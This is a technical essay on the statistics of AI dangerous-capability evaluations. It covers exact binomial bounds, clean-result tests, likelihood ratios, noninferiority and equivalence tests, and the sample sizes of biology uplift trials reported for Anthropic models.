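The main argument for making developers prove safety is that a false clearance could contribute to many deaths, while a false alarm usually means delay or unnecessary safeguards. Developers also control most of what determines a test's quality, including the number of attempts and the elicitation effort, so they are best placed to improve a test that is too weak. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who rely on a model's inability to cause harm must show a large margin of safety, because improvements to the tools around a model can make it more dangerous after release.

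One objection is that no developer can supply such a proof. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities because of unsolved fundamental limitations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell whether a model has definitely reached a threshold when testers must measure a substitute, such as whether the model helps someone pass a written test on making a pathogen. Sampling error is also a serious obstacle when harms are very rare. Kaur calculates that 100,000 trials without harm would not halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model causes harm in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 trials and an acceptable one causes harm half as often.

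A rule-out test requires only evidence at a stated error rate, however, not absolute proof. If the limit is a 50% success rate, 40 successes in 100 attempts provide that evidence. Enough attempts can make sampling error acceptably small unless the harm is very rare, but they cannot rule out that better prompts would have raised the score. Although that doubt exists under either presumption, it counts against release when the evaluator presumes danger and is easy to overlook when the evaluator presumes safety.

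False alarms also do harm, because a developer that treats a safe model as above the threshold may delay a useful product or add filters that block legitimate biologists. The amount of harm depends on what the policy requires. A false alarm on the virology test would have changed little for Anthropic, since Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protections anyway, but one at OpenAI's Critical level could halt a model's development. If such a halt were so harmful that a false clearance would be only three times as bad, the cut-off would rise from 5% to 25%. An evaluator with a prior of 80% would then clear the model that succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts, which they would not have cleared at the 5% cut-off.

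## Showing that a success rate lies below a limit

Limits on dangerous abilities may need to be much lower than the 50% in the earlier examples, because an attack that works once in 100 tries can still be worth trying. At low limits, the usual standard-error formula becomes inaccurate, and a test needs hundreds or thousands of attempts.

### The exact test and the upper bound

Suppose the limit is 10%, the tester plans 50 independent attempts, and the chance of a false clearance must not exceed 5%. In the exact binomial test, the tester calculates how likely a model with a true rate of exactly 10% is to produce each low count. The probability of no successes is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. The probability of exactly one is 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹, or 2.9%, because the success could come on any of the 50 attempts. The probability of exactly two is 7.8%. The tester adds these probabilities, starting with no successes,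 and stops before the total exceeds 5%. The total is 3.4% for one success or fewer and 11.2% for two or fewer, so the model passes only if it has at most one success.

For *k* successes in *n* attempts and a limit of *p*₀, the p-value is

P(X ≤ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*₀^*i* (1 − *p*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* attempts succeed. The model passes if the p-value is 5% or less.

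Because counts are whole numbers, the real error rate at the limit is usually below the nominal one, here 3.4% instead of 5%. In a small study, this can leave no passing score. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, gives the example of a 3% limit, a 1% error rate and 100 attempts. A model exactly at the limit would have no successes 4.8% of the time, which is more than 1%, so even zero successes would not be a pass. The study would need at least 152 attempts for a pass to be possible.

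The Clopper-Pearson upper bound uses the same calculation to find the highest true rate consistent with the data. The tester raises the assumed rate until the chance of so few successes falls to 5%. The bound is 9.1% for one success in 50 attempts, which is below the 10% limit, and 12.1% for two successes, which is above it. The bound always agrees with the test, but it is more useful in a report because readers can compare it with any limit. Statistical software computes it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

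The bound is called "exact" because, whatever the true rate, the bound is at or above it at least 95% of the time (Scholz, 2007). For most true rates the figure is higher than 95%, so the method is conservative. The standard-error formula does not guarantee even 95%. In an example from NIST's *Confidence intervals*, 4 of 20 items are defective, and the upper end of the exact 90% interval, which is also the one-sided 95% bound, is 40.1%. The standard-error formula gives 34.7%, so the same result would pass a 35% limit under the formula but not under the exact method. With no successes, the formula gives a standard error and a bound of zero, however few attempts the model made. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, recommends exact or Bayesian methods for samples below about 20 to 40.

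### When the model never succeeds

Many reports of a missing capability rest on a clean result, meaning no successes at all. The exact test then has only one term. A model at the limit *p* fails every one of *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the tester needs this to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The inequality reverses because both logarithms are negative. For a 5% limit the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 attempts without a success. A 1% limit requires 299 such attempts (298.1 rounded up), and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995.

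Solving for *p* instead gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) after *n* clean attempts. For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. This approximation is the "rule of three", which doctors use when no cases of a side effect appear in a drug trial. After 300 clean attempts it gives a bound of 1%. After 10 it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples over 30. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal discussion of the problem.

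The 3 applies to a 5% error rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other error rates. If the tester accepts only a 1% error rate, the 3 becomes 4.6, and showing that the success rate is below 1% takes 459 attempts with no successes.

A test with no successes never shows that the true success rate is zero. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 independent attempts.

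### Why safe models fail the clean-result test

The 299-attempt test limits false clearances, but it is hard to pass. A model fails if a single attempt succeeds, which will often happen even when its true success rate is well below the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 0.999²⁹⁹ chance, or 74%, of having no successes. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance is only 22%, a figure that *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) also reports.

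If the test allows no successes, making more attempts increases the chance that a model below the limit will fail it, because any attempt could succeed. The tester can avoid this by making more attempts and allowing a few successes. Each row of this table is a test of a 1% limit with an error rate of at most 5%.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
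|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 1,049 | 5 | over 99% | 98% | 57% |
| about 1,940 | 12 | over 99% | over 99% | 82% |

Which row to use depends on how far below the limit the tester expects the model's success rate to be. If the expected rate is 0.1%, allowing one success raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92% for 174 extra attempts. If it is 0.5%, a good chance of passing requires more than six times as many attempts as the test that allows no successes. *KinyaMed* (2026) works through the same choice for a system that sorts cases by urgency and should label critical cases as routine less than 1% of the time. With the test's error rate set at a stricter 2.5%, 368 cases are enough if the system makes no such mistakes. For an 80% chance of passing, the test needs 720 cases if the true rate is 0.2% and 2,470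 if it is 0.5%.

The tester has to fix the number of allowed successes before testing starts. Suppose a tester plans 299 attempts, sees one success, and then decides to continue to 473 because the table allows one success in that many attempts. A model exactly at the limit can now pass with either no successes in 299 attempts or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Designs that let the tester check results partway through need their own cutoffs.

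The limit and the confidence level are also easy to confuse. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% takes 29 runs without a failure, or 46 runs with one. Collins gives these numbers in a summary for statisticians but says they support a claim of 95% reliability at 90% confidence. That claim sets the failure limit at 5% and would need 45 runs without a failure.

In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive the exact test and its power curves for AI capabilities. They observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't do it at a rate that matters for policy. Their criticism of published negative findings depends on the threshold that each policy claim implies. If a model fails all 20 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 14%. That could support a claim that the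 model succeeds less than one time in five, but not less than one time in 100. With fewer than 299 attempts, a test of a 1% limit has no power, because even a model that always fails can't pass.

### Clean results on tasks with several steps

Some dangerous tasks are so long that a model almost never completes one. Testers may then divide the task into milestones, start the model from a prepared state before each milestone, and record whether the model reaches it. If the model always fails, they have zero successes for each milestone but no direct measurement of the whole task.

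The implications depend on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. Suppose a task has four milestones, the model passes each with probability 5%, and an attacker makes 100 attempts at individual milestones. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about 0.06%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes out of 100, and its chance is 74%.

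In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give an example with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. They calculate how many attempts an attacker could make for which these failures still support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If failures erase all progress, the claim is supported for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the model keeps its progress, the same 40 failures support it for only ten. A developer who reports only failures therefore also needs to say whether an attacker could save progress, such as half-finished code.

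The calculation assumes that the model's chance of passing a milestone is never higher during a real attack than it is from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. It could be wrong if the model learns from its earlier failures or if a skilled user guides it past an obstacle. The milestone tests do not check for either.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

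The same arithmetic applies to surveys. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff to help decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It asked whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around it) would more likely than not make it a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 said yes. If they were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of technical staff who would say yes is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%.

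This bound applies to the share of staff who hold a particular opinion and does not measure the model's ability. If the staff as a whole misjudged the model, surveying more of them would bring the bound closer to zero without making the conclusion about the model more accurate. The sample was also not random. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, but for this one Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. That makes the sample more representative of the company, but it may include people with less experience of what the model can do.

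Anthropic also reached the count of zero only after following up on some of the answers. Initially, 11 people said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five people in the last two groups, partly because some of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. It reports that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. With the initial count of 5 out of 16, the upper bound is 55%.

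Whether the change matters depends on the limit, and Anthropic had not set one in advance. It wrote only that it would expect a model over the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all internal domains. If "many" means at least half of the staff, 0 of 16 is very strong evidence that the model is below the threshold, with a p-value of about 0.002%. The first count of 5 of 16 has a p-value of 10.5% and would not be enough to show this, so the result depends on the follow-up interviews. Those interviews may well have corrected real misunderstandings, but Anthropic describes no similar interviews with the 11 who had said no, and questioning only those who said yes can only lower the count. It would be safer to ask all 16 the same clarifying questions before counting the answers.

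### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound does not tell a decision-maker how much more confident to be that a model is safe. Kaur approaches that question through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result from an unsafe model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. If the unsafe model causes harm in a share *p*ᵤ of trials and the acceptable one in a share *p*ₛ, the ratio after *n* clean trials is

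[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 changes almost nothing.

Kaur's main example is a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Suppose an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. The unsafe model would give no harmful responses 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77%, a ratio of 0.77. After seeing such a clean result, someone who began with even odds would still put the probability that the model is unsafe at 44%. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%. A clean result on this benchmark can therefore be strong evidence about common harms but is very weak evidence about rare ones.

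Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds with a given budget of trials. When harm is rare, the ratio is close to e^(−*n p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)), where *r* is *p*ₛ divided by *p*ᵤ. Kaur assumes that *r* is one half and that nobody can run more than 100,000 trials. The ratio can then fall to 0.5 only if *p*ᵤ is at least ln 2 / 50,000, which gives the boundary of about 1.4 in 100,000 from the previous section. Halving the odds is a low standard, and cutting them by a factor of 20 would require *p*ᵤ to be at least 6 in 100,000.

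The assumption that the acceptable model causes half as much harm matters less than it may seem. If the acceptable model caused no harm, the boundary would fall from 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000, the lowest value any choice of *r* can give. If it caused only 10% less harm than the unsafe model, the boundary would rise to about 7 in 100,000.

A more questionable simplification is that every unsafe model has the same rate. Some unsafe models would be far over the limit and would seldom produce a clean result. Suppose that in the 520-prompt example an unsafe model were equally likely to have a rate of 0.1% or 1%. The ratio would fall from 0.77 to 0.39, and someone who started with even odds would end with a 28% probability that the model is unsafe, instead of 44%. But most of the gain comes from ruling out the 1% models, and the tester has learned little about those at 0.1%.

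Kaur also assumes that trials are approximately independent. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, which makes an unsafe model more likely to produce a clean result and so weakens the evidence. Adapting each prompt to the model's last answer also breaks the assumption, but it can help the tester. Kaur therefore treats a whole campaign by a skilled tester as one trial. If such a campaign would break through 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed set of prompts at the 0.1% rate would need about 4,400 clean trials to give equally strong evidence. If the campaign would also break through 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67, so a failed attack can be weak evidence even when the attack usually succeeds against unsafe models.

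These campaign figures are hypothetical. To get real ones, a developer would have to run the same campaign on two reference models, one known to have the dangerous ability and one known to lack it. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build models known to have the ability but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against them.

Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that divides a rare event into a series of less rare stages and multiplies their probabilities. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 might be divided into five stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per stage would estimate the whole probability to within about 20%, while 5,000 direct trials would most likely not produce the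 event at all. The method works on the model's internal activations, so outside testers who can only send prompts can't use it. It also needs a score for how close each run came to the event, which is hard to define for something like a working virus protocol. Because such a method exists, Kaur's boundary applies to repeated sampling from a fixed set of prompts, not to every possible test.

A single success can be evidence that a model is safe or unsafe, depending on the rates being compared. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%, one harmful answer in 520 multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result cuts those odds to about a seventh, because an unsafe model would have given about five harmful answers on average. A larger test can tolerate a few successes for the same reason. This reasoning applies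 to claims about how often a model succeeds. If the policy concerns whether the model can do something at all, one success that testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive evidence that it can.

### Bayesian upper bounds

Given the data and a prior, the model's success rate has a 95% probability of being below the Bayesian upper bound. The exact bound cannot be interpreted this way. The Bayesian bound is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know, but it requires a prior over all possible success rates. Lu calls the choice of prior both a challenge and an added flexibility.

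The next table gives the bounds under four priors after clean results of three sizes. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates close to 0% and 100%. The third prior starts from the uniform one and adds an earlier model's record of 4 successes in 8 attempts, as if the new model had made them. The fourth gives a 50% probability to the model being completely incapable and spreads the rest evenly over all rates.

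| Method | 16 clean attempts | 59 clean attempts | 299 clean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, no prior | 17% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Uniform prior | 16% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 11% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Earlier model's 4 in 8 | 33% | 13% | 2.9% |
| Half the probability on a rate of zero | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

After 59 clean attempts, the bound ranges from 0% to 13%, depending on the prior. The prior in the last row gives a bound of exactly zero after only 18 clean attempts, because by then the probability that the model is completely incapable has reached 95%. More data bring the other bounds closer together, but including the earlier model's eight attempts in the prior still triples the bound after 299 attempts.

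Default priors can also weaken the protection against false clearance. With the Jeffreys prior, a model is cleared against a 1% limit after about 190 clean attempts, instead of the 299 that the exact test requires. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce 190 clean attempts in a row about 15% of the time, three times the error rate that the exact test allows. A regulator who has promised to clear such a model less than 5% of the time can still report a Bayesian bound, but should use the exact test for the verdict.

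## Testing whether a new model is no more dangerous than a reference

Testers may be able to compare a model with a reference even when nobody can justify a fixed limit such as 1% or 50%, as is the case for many dangerous tasks. For example, a developer that has compressed or lightly retrained a model it had already cleared may want to know whether the change made it more dangerous. Or a policy may define danger as uplift, which requires comparing people who use the model with people who don't. The tester measures the difference from the reference (the earlier model or the control group) and checks it against the margin, the largest tolerable difference. The next section covers how to set the margin.

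Some errors cancel in a comparison because they affect both models. If the graders are too strict, for example, both models lose marks. But if the developer mistakenly cleared an earlier model that was above the threshold and uses it as the reference, a new model that matches it is above the threshold too.

### The noninferiority test

Medical researchers use noninferiority tests to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. These tests also work for AI models. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, used one to find how many labelled training examples an open model needed before its accuracy was noninferior to that of a closed competitor. The number ranged from 250 to 8,000, and on one dataset even the largest number Brom tried was not enough. In a test of dangerous abilities, "worse" means more dangerous rather than less accurate, so the tester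 has to show that the new model's success rate is below the reference's rate plus the margin.

The tester presumes that the new model is over the margin and looks for evidence against this. Let *p*₁ be the new model's observed success rate in *n*₁ attempts, *p*₀ the reference's rate in *n*₀ attempts, and *m* the margin. The new model passes at the 5% level if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + 1.645 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀) < *m*.

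The left side is the upper 95% confidence limit for the difference, and the square root is the standard error of the difference. When either model has only a few successes or failures, the tester needs an exact or similar method instead of this approximation.

Suppose the reference succeeds in 200 of 400 attempts (50%) and the new model in 208 of 400 (52%). The difference is 2 points with a standard error of 3.5, so the upper limit is 7.8 points. The new model passes if the allowed margin is 10 points but fails if it is 5. An ordinary test for a difference gives a p-value of 0.57, which does not show that the models are equally dangerous.

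If each model made 5,000 attempts and the rates stayed the same, the upper limit would fall to 3.6 points and the new model would pass under the 5-point margin. The difference would also be statistically significant, with a p-value just under 0.05. These results are compatible because the data would show that the new model is slightly more capable, but by no more than the evaluator agreed to tolerate.

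### The equivalence test

An equivalence test also checks the other direction: whether the difference lies between −*m* and +*m*. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which Schuirmann favoured for generic drugs. The first tests the claim that the new model is higher by at least the margin, and the second tests the claim that it is lower by at least the margin. The tester concludes that the two models are equivalent only after rejecting both claims, each at the 5% level. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a practical primer on the procedure.

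*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that the pair of tests gives the same decision as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. Each test allows a 5% error at its own end, but the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference cannot be both above the upper margin and below the lower one. In the example with 400 attempts, the 90% interval runs from −3.8 to 7.8 points, so the models pass as equivalent within 10 points but not within 5.

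*NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, gives a real example of a difference that is detectable but small. Its equivalence tests compared each model's accuracy in the two languages, with a margin of 10 points either way. All 12 models that scored well enough to test had equivalent accuracy in both languages. For four of them, an ordinary test also found a significant difference between the languages, but none of these differences was larger than 4.8 points.

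A tester can also report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, does this with more than 11,000 paired trials. In the example with 400 attempts, the smallest margin is 7.8 points. A regulator who prefers a different margin can then apply that margin without redoing the analysis. The reported figure can't replace a margin set in advance, because a developer could otherwise see the 7.8 and decide that 8 points was acceptable.

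### When one direction is enough

A safety decision usually needs only the noninferiority test. If a new model is 12 points less capable than the reference at making weapons, it fails a 5-point equivalence test, but there is no safety reason to hold it back. A large drop is still worth investigating, because the testers may have prompted the new model badly.

A one-sided comparison is also enough when a developer tests one snapshot of a model and releases another, as Anthropic did in its human trials for Opus 4.6. The danger is that the released model is more capable than the snapshot, and a noninferiority test with the snapshot as the reference would check for this directly.

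Errors in both directions matter when a developer wants to replace an expensive test with a cheaper one, because scores that are too low lead to false clearances and scores that are too high lead to false alarms. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, makes this kind of check by comparing a single run with the model's randomness setting at zero against the average of three runs at the default setting. The check covers five models and six languages, with 100 items per language for each task. The two procedures count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the average difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

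This kind of check covers only the average error across models. A cheap test could score one model 8 points too low and another 8 points too high, and still pass when the tester pools the two. A developer using the cheap test for safety verdicts should therefore check each model separately, especially the most capable ones.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

The number of attempts depends on the margin, the error rate and the power, which here is the chance of passing when the new model and the reference are truly the same. Suppose both success rates are near 50%, the margin is 5 points, the error rate is 5% and the tester wants 90% power. The upper limit sits 1.645 standard errors above the observed difference. To keep it below the margin in 90% of trials, the tester needs room for another 1.282 standard errors of bad luck. The margin must therefore be at least 2.927 standard errors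 wide, which gives

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,713 attempts per model.

An equivalence test can fail because of chance variation in either direction. The tester has to split the 10% chance of failing between the two ends, 5% at each, so the z-value rises from 1.282 to 1.645. The test then needs about 2,165 attempts per model, 26% more than a test in one direction.

Comparing a new model with a fixed limit 5 points away would take only 857 attempts. Comparing it with a reference takes twice as many for each of them, because both rates are uncertain. Developers can skip the attempts on the reference if they already have enough results for it under the same conditions.

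All these figures assume that the true difference is zero. If the new model is 2 points more capable, it is only 3 points from the margin, and 90% power requires about 4,760 attempts per model. If it is 2 points less capable, the noninferiority test requires only about 870. New models are usually more capable than old ones, so a developer that plans for no difference will often run a test too small to clear a model within the margin.

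### What pairing saves

If both models attempt the same tasks, the tester can compare them task by task. Tasks that both models solve, or that neither solves, add nothing to the difference. What matters is how often the two disagree. With *b* tasks that only the new model solves and *c* that only the reference solves, out of *n* tasks, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

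Suppose each model attempts the same 500 tasks once and solves about half. The new model solves 52 that the reference fails, and the reference solves 44 that the new model fails. The difference is 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0 and an upper limit of 4.8. The upper limit is below the 5-point margin, so the new model passes. A tester who ignored the pairing would calculate a standard error of 3.2 and an upper limit of 6.8, and fail the model.

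The table shows the number of attempts needed per model for 90% power and a 5% error rate when the true rates are equal and near 50%. The paired columns apply when the models disagree on 20% of tasks.

| Margin | Noninferiority, separate tasks | Equivalence, separate tasks | Noninferiority, paired | Equivalence, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 429 | 542 | 172 | 217 |
| 5 points | 1,713 | 2,165 | 686 | 866 |
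| 2 points | 10,705 | 13,528 | 4,282 | 5,412 |

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how much pairing reduces the number of test items needed, using 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical compressed model disagreed with its original on 12% of items, and pairing cut the number needed by a factor of 4.2. The factor ranged from 2.3 on a set of mathematics problems to 14.7 on a reasoning benchmark. Singh's tables of required items are too low for an equivalence test because the formula allows for chance error in only one direction. With the number of items listed, the chance of passing is 60% instead of the stated 80%. This error does not affect the reduction from pairing.

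Compression leaves most of a model's answers unchanged. A new generation of models will probably disagree with the old one more often, so pairing would save less. Randomness also limits the saving, since even two runs of the same model disagree on some tasks. If the model has a 50% chance of success on every task, two runs disagree half the time and pairing saves nothing. If it has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, two runs disagree on 18% of tasks, and a 5-point noninferiority test needs about 620 tasks instead of 1,713.

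A small overall difference can also hide large changes on individual tasks. In one of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of the same model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on nearly 18% of them. In a weapons test, a new model might become able to do the one step that used to stop an attacker but fail at several unimportant steps it could do before, and its average score would stay the same or fall. Readers can check for this if testers report the disagreements alongside the overall difference.

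### The creative biology uplift trial

Human trials are far smaller than automated tests. The creative biology trial for Opus 4.6 had only 20 participants. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the control group, and Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and the earlier Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not report the size of each group, the spread of the scores or a confidence interval, so readers have to make assumptions to work out how much uplift the trial could rule out.

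Suppose each group had ten people and a standard deviation equal to half its mean score. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms. The standard error of the logarithm of each mean is about 0.5/√10, or 0.158, and for the logarithm of the ratio it is √(0.158² + 0.158²), or 0.224. With groups this small, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.73 instead of 1.645, which gives a margin of 1.73 × 0.224, or 0.39. The logarithm of the observed ratio, 2, is 0.69, so the interval runs from 0.69 − 0.39 to 0.69 + 0.39. Converting back gives an uplift of between 1.36 and 2.95.

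Under these assumptions, the trial excludes a fivefold uplift but not a 2.5-fold one. If the true uplift were twofold, a trial would need about 86 people per group to have a 90% chance of excluding 2.5-fold. If the standard deviation were as large as the mean, the interval would run from roughly 0.9 to 4.3, which would still exclude a fivefold uplift but would no longer show that the model helped.

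The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is weaker than it sounds. Even if the ten people using each model had the same average score, the 90% interval for the ratio would be 0.68 to 1.47 under the first set of assumptions. Opus 4.6 could have raised scores by almost half compared with Opus 4.5 without the trial detecting it.

### Designing a trial around a fivefold uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. Because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, they want a trial at the 5% significance level to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as fivefold.

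Few published trials report enough data for the equivalence test that should follow a non-significant result. Of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four give no sample size, and four report only that the difference was not significant. Nobody outside those projects can calculate the interval for the uplift that the equivalence test requires.

A trial that can detect a fivefold uplift may still be too small to rule one out. If 6.6% of the control group succeed, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about 50 to 60 people per group are enough to detect a rise to 33% with 95% power. But if the model has no effect, only three or four people in each group will succeed, and the ratio of such small counts is very imprecise. Ruling out a fivefold uplift with the same power would take well over 100 people per group. A researcher who wants to claim safety should calculate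 the sample size for the equivalence test, not just for the test of a difference.

The success rate of the control group is hard to predict. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core tasks. At those rates, 90% power required about 75 people per group. Both groups' actual success rates were far lower. Their published 95% interval implies a 90% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.2 for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore rules out a 2.5-fold uplift, but the 95% interval does not.

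A statistically significant effect can also leave open whether a model is safe. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 for the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer with and without models. If the control group's accuracy was exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to accuracy about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high with models. The models clearly helped, but the trial does not rule out a fivefold uplift.

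The uplift ratio is infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds and at least one assisted person does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, but in a small trial it can easily happen by chance. If the true success rate is 5% with or without the model and each group has 20 people, the chance of this result is 23%. Testing the difference in success rates avoids dividing by zero, but the margin must then be in percentage points.

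### Assay sensitivity

A badly run trial can make two different things look alike. Drug researchers call a trial's ability to detect a real difference assay sensitivity. A trial meant to prove that a drug works will usually fail if its sensitivity is poor, so the company has a reason to make it sensitive. In a noninferiority trial, however, poor sensitivity helps the product pass. The presumption of danger protects against trials that are too small, but not against trials with poor assay sensitivity.

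Suppose a broken tool makes a hacking task impossible, and the reference and the new model each fail all 500 attempts. The upper bound on the new model's success rate is 0.6%, so it easily passes a noninferiority test with a 5-point margin. More attempts would make the result look more convincing, even though the task can't reveal a difference between the models. Tasks that both models nearly always solve can also hide a difference.

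Trials with people can also understate a difference because some participants don't follow their group assignment. If a model raises the success rate from 20% to 40% but half the assisted group never use it, the measured difference is 10 percentage points instead of 20. The difference also shrinks if control participants secretly use a model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 control participants reported occasionally using AI tools, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

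Dropouts can also affect the result. In that trial's cell culture task, 68.8% of all participants assigned to models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a gap of 13.5 points. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap of 17.2 points. Analysing everyone is normally the cautious choice, because it preserves the random assignment and tends to understate an effect. In a noninferiority test, however, understating the effect can make a more dangerous model pass, so researchers should report both analyses and be wary if only one passes.

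The task itself can also remove the model's advantage. Novices with and without models did about equally well on one virology task. *LLM Novice Uplift* suggests that this may be because participants received the standard scientific paper on the method, which a model might otherwise have helped them find.

Testers can check a test's sensitivity by including a comparison whose answer they know. An automated test could include an older model that is clearly weaker, and a human trial could include a control group with only internet access alongside the groups using the old and new models. If the test does not distinguish the weaker model or the control group from the rest, a result showing that the old and new models are similar means little. If it does, it can detect differences of about that size but may miss smaller ones.

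Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone, which can show whether participants failed to use its full capabilities. Anthropic's virology protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it evaluated in April 2026, included both checks. Twelve biologists with the model wrote significantly better protocols than six with only the internet, so the trial could detect at least a large effect. In five runs without a human, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the assisted biologists' 4.3, which suggests that the participants did not limit its performance much.

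In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and expert graders judged the results consistent with those of earlier models. Anthropic does not describe a control group. The similar results could mean that the new model was no more helpful than earlier ones, or that the task and graders could not have revealed a difference.

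## Setting the margin and stopping it from drifting

The choice of margin can decide a comparison. In the example with 400 attempts per model, the new model passed with a 10-point margin and failed with a 5-point margin on the same data. Someone has to justify the margin and also make sure that increases within the margin from one model to the next do not add up to a large increase in danger.

### How drug regulators justify a margin

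Companies usually run non-inferiority trials when an effective drug already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes two steps for setting the margin. The company first estimates M1, the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by M1 may have no effect. The company then chooses M2, the largest loss of that effect that is medically acceptable. M2 can't exceed M1 and is usually smaller.

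One of the FDA's examples is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that an existing drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower 95% limit of 2.1. The cautious figure of 2.1 became M1. A new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase of 1.05 points in the death rate, and the drug won approval.

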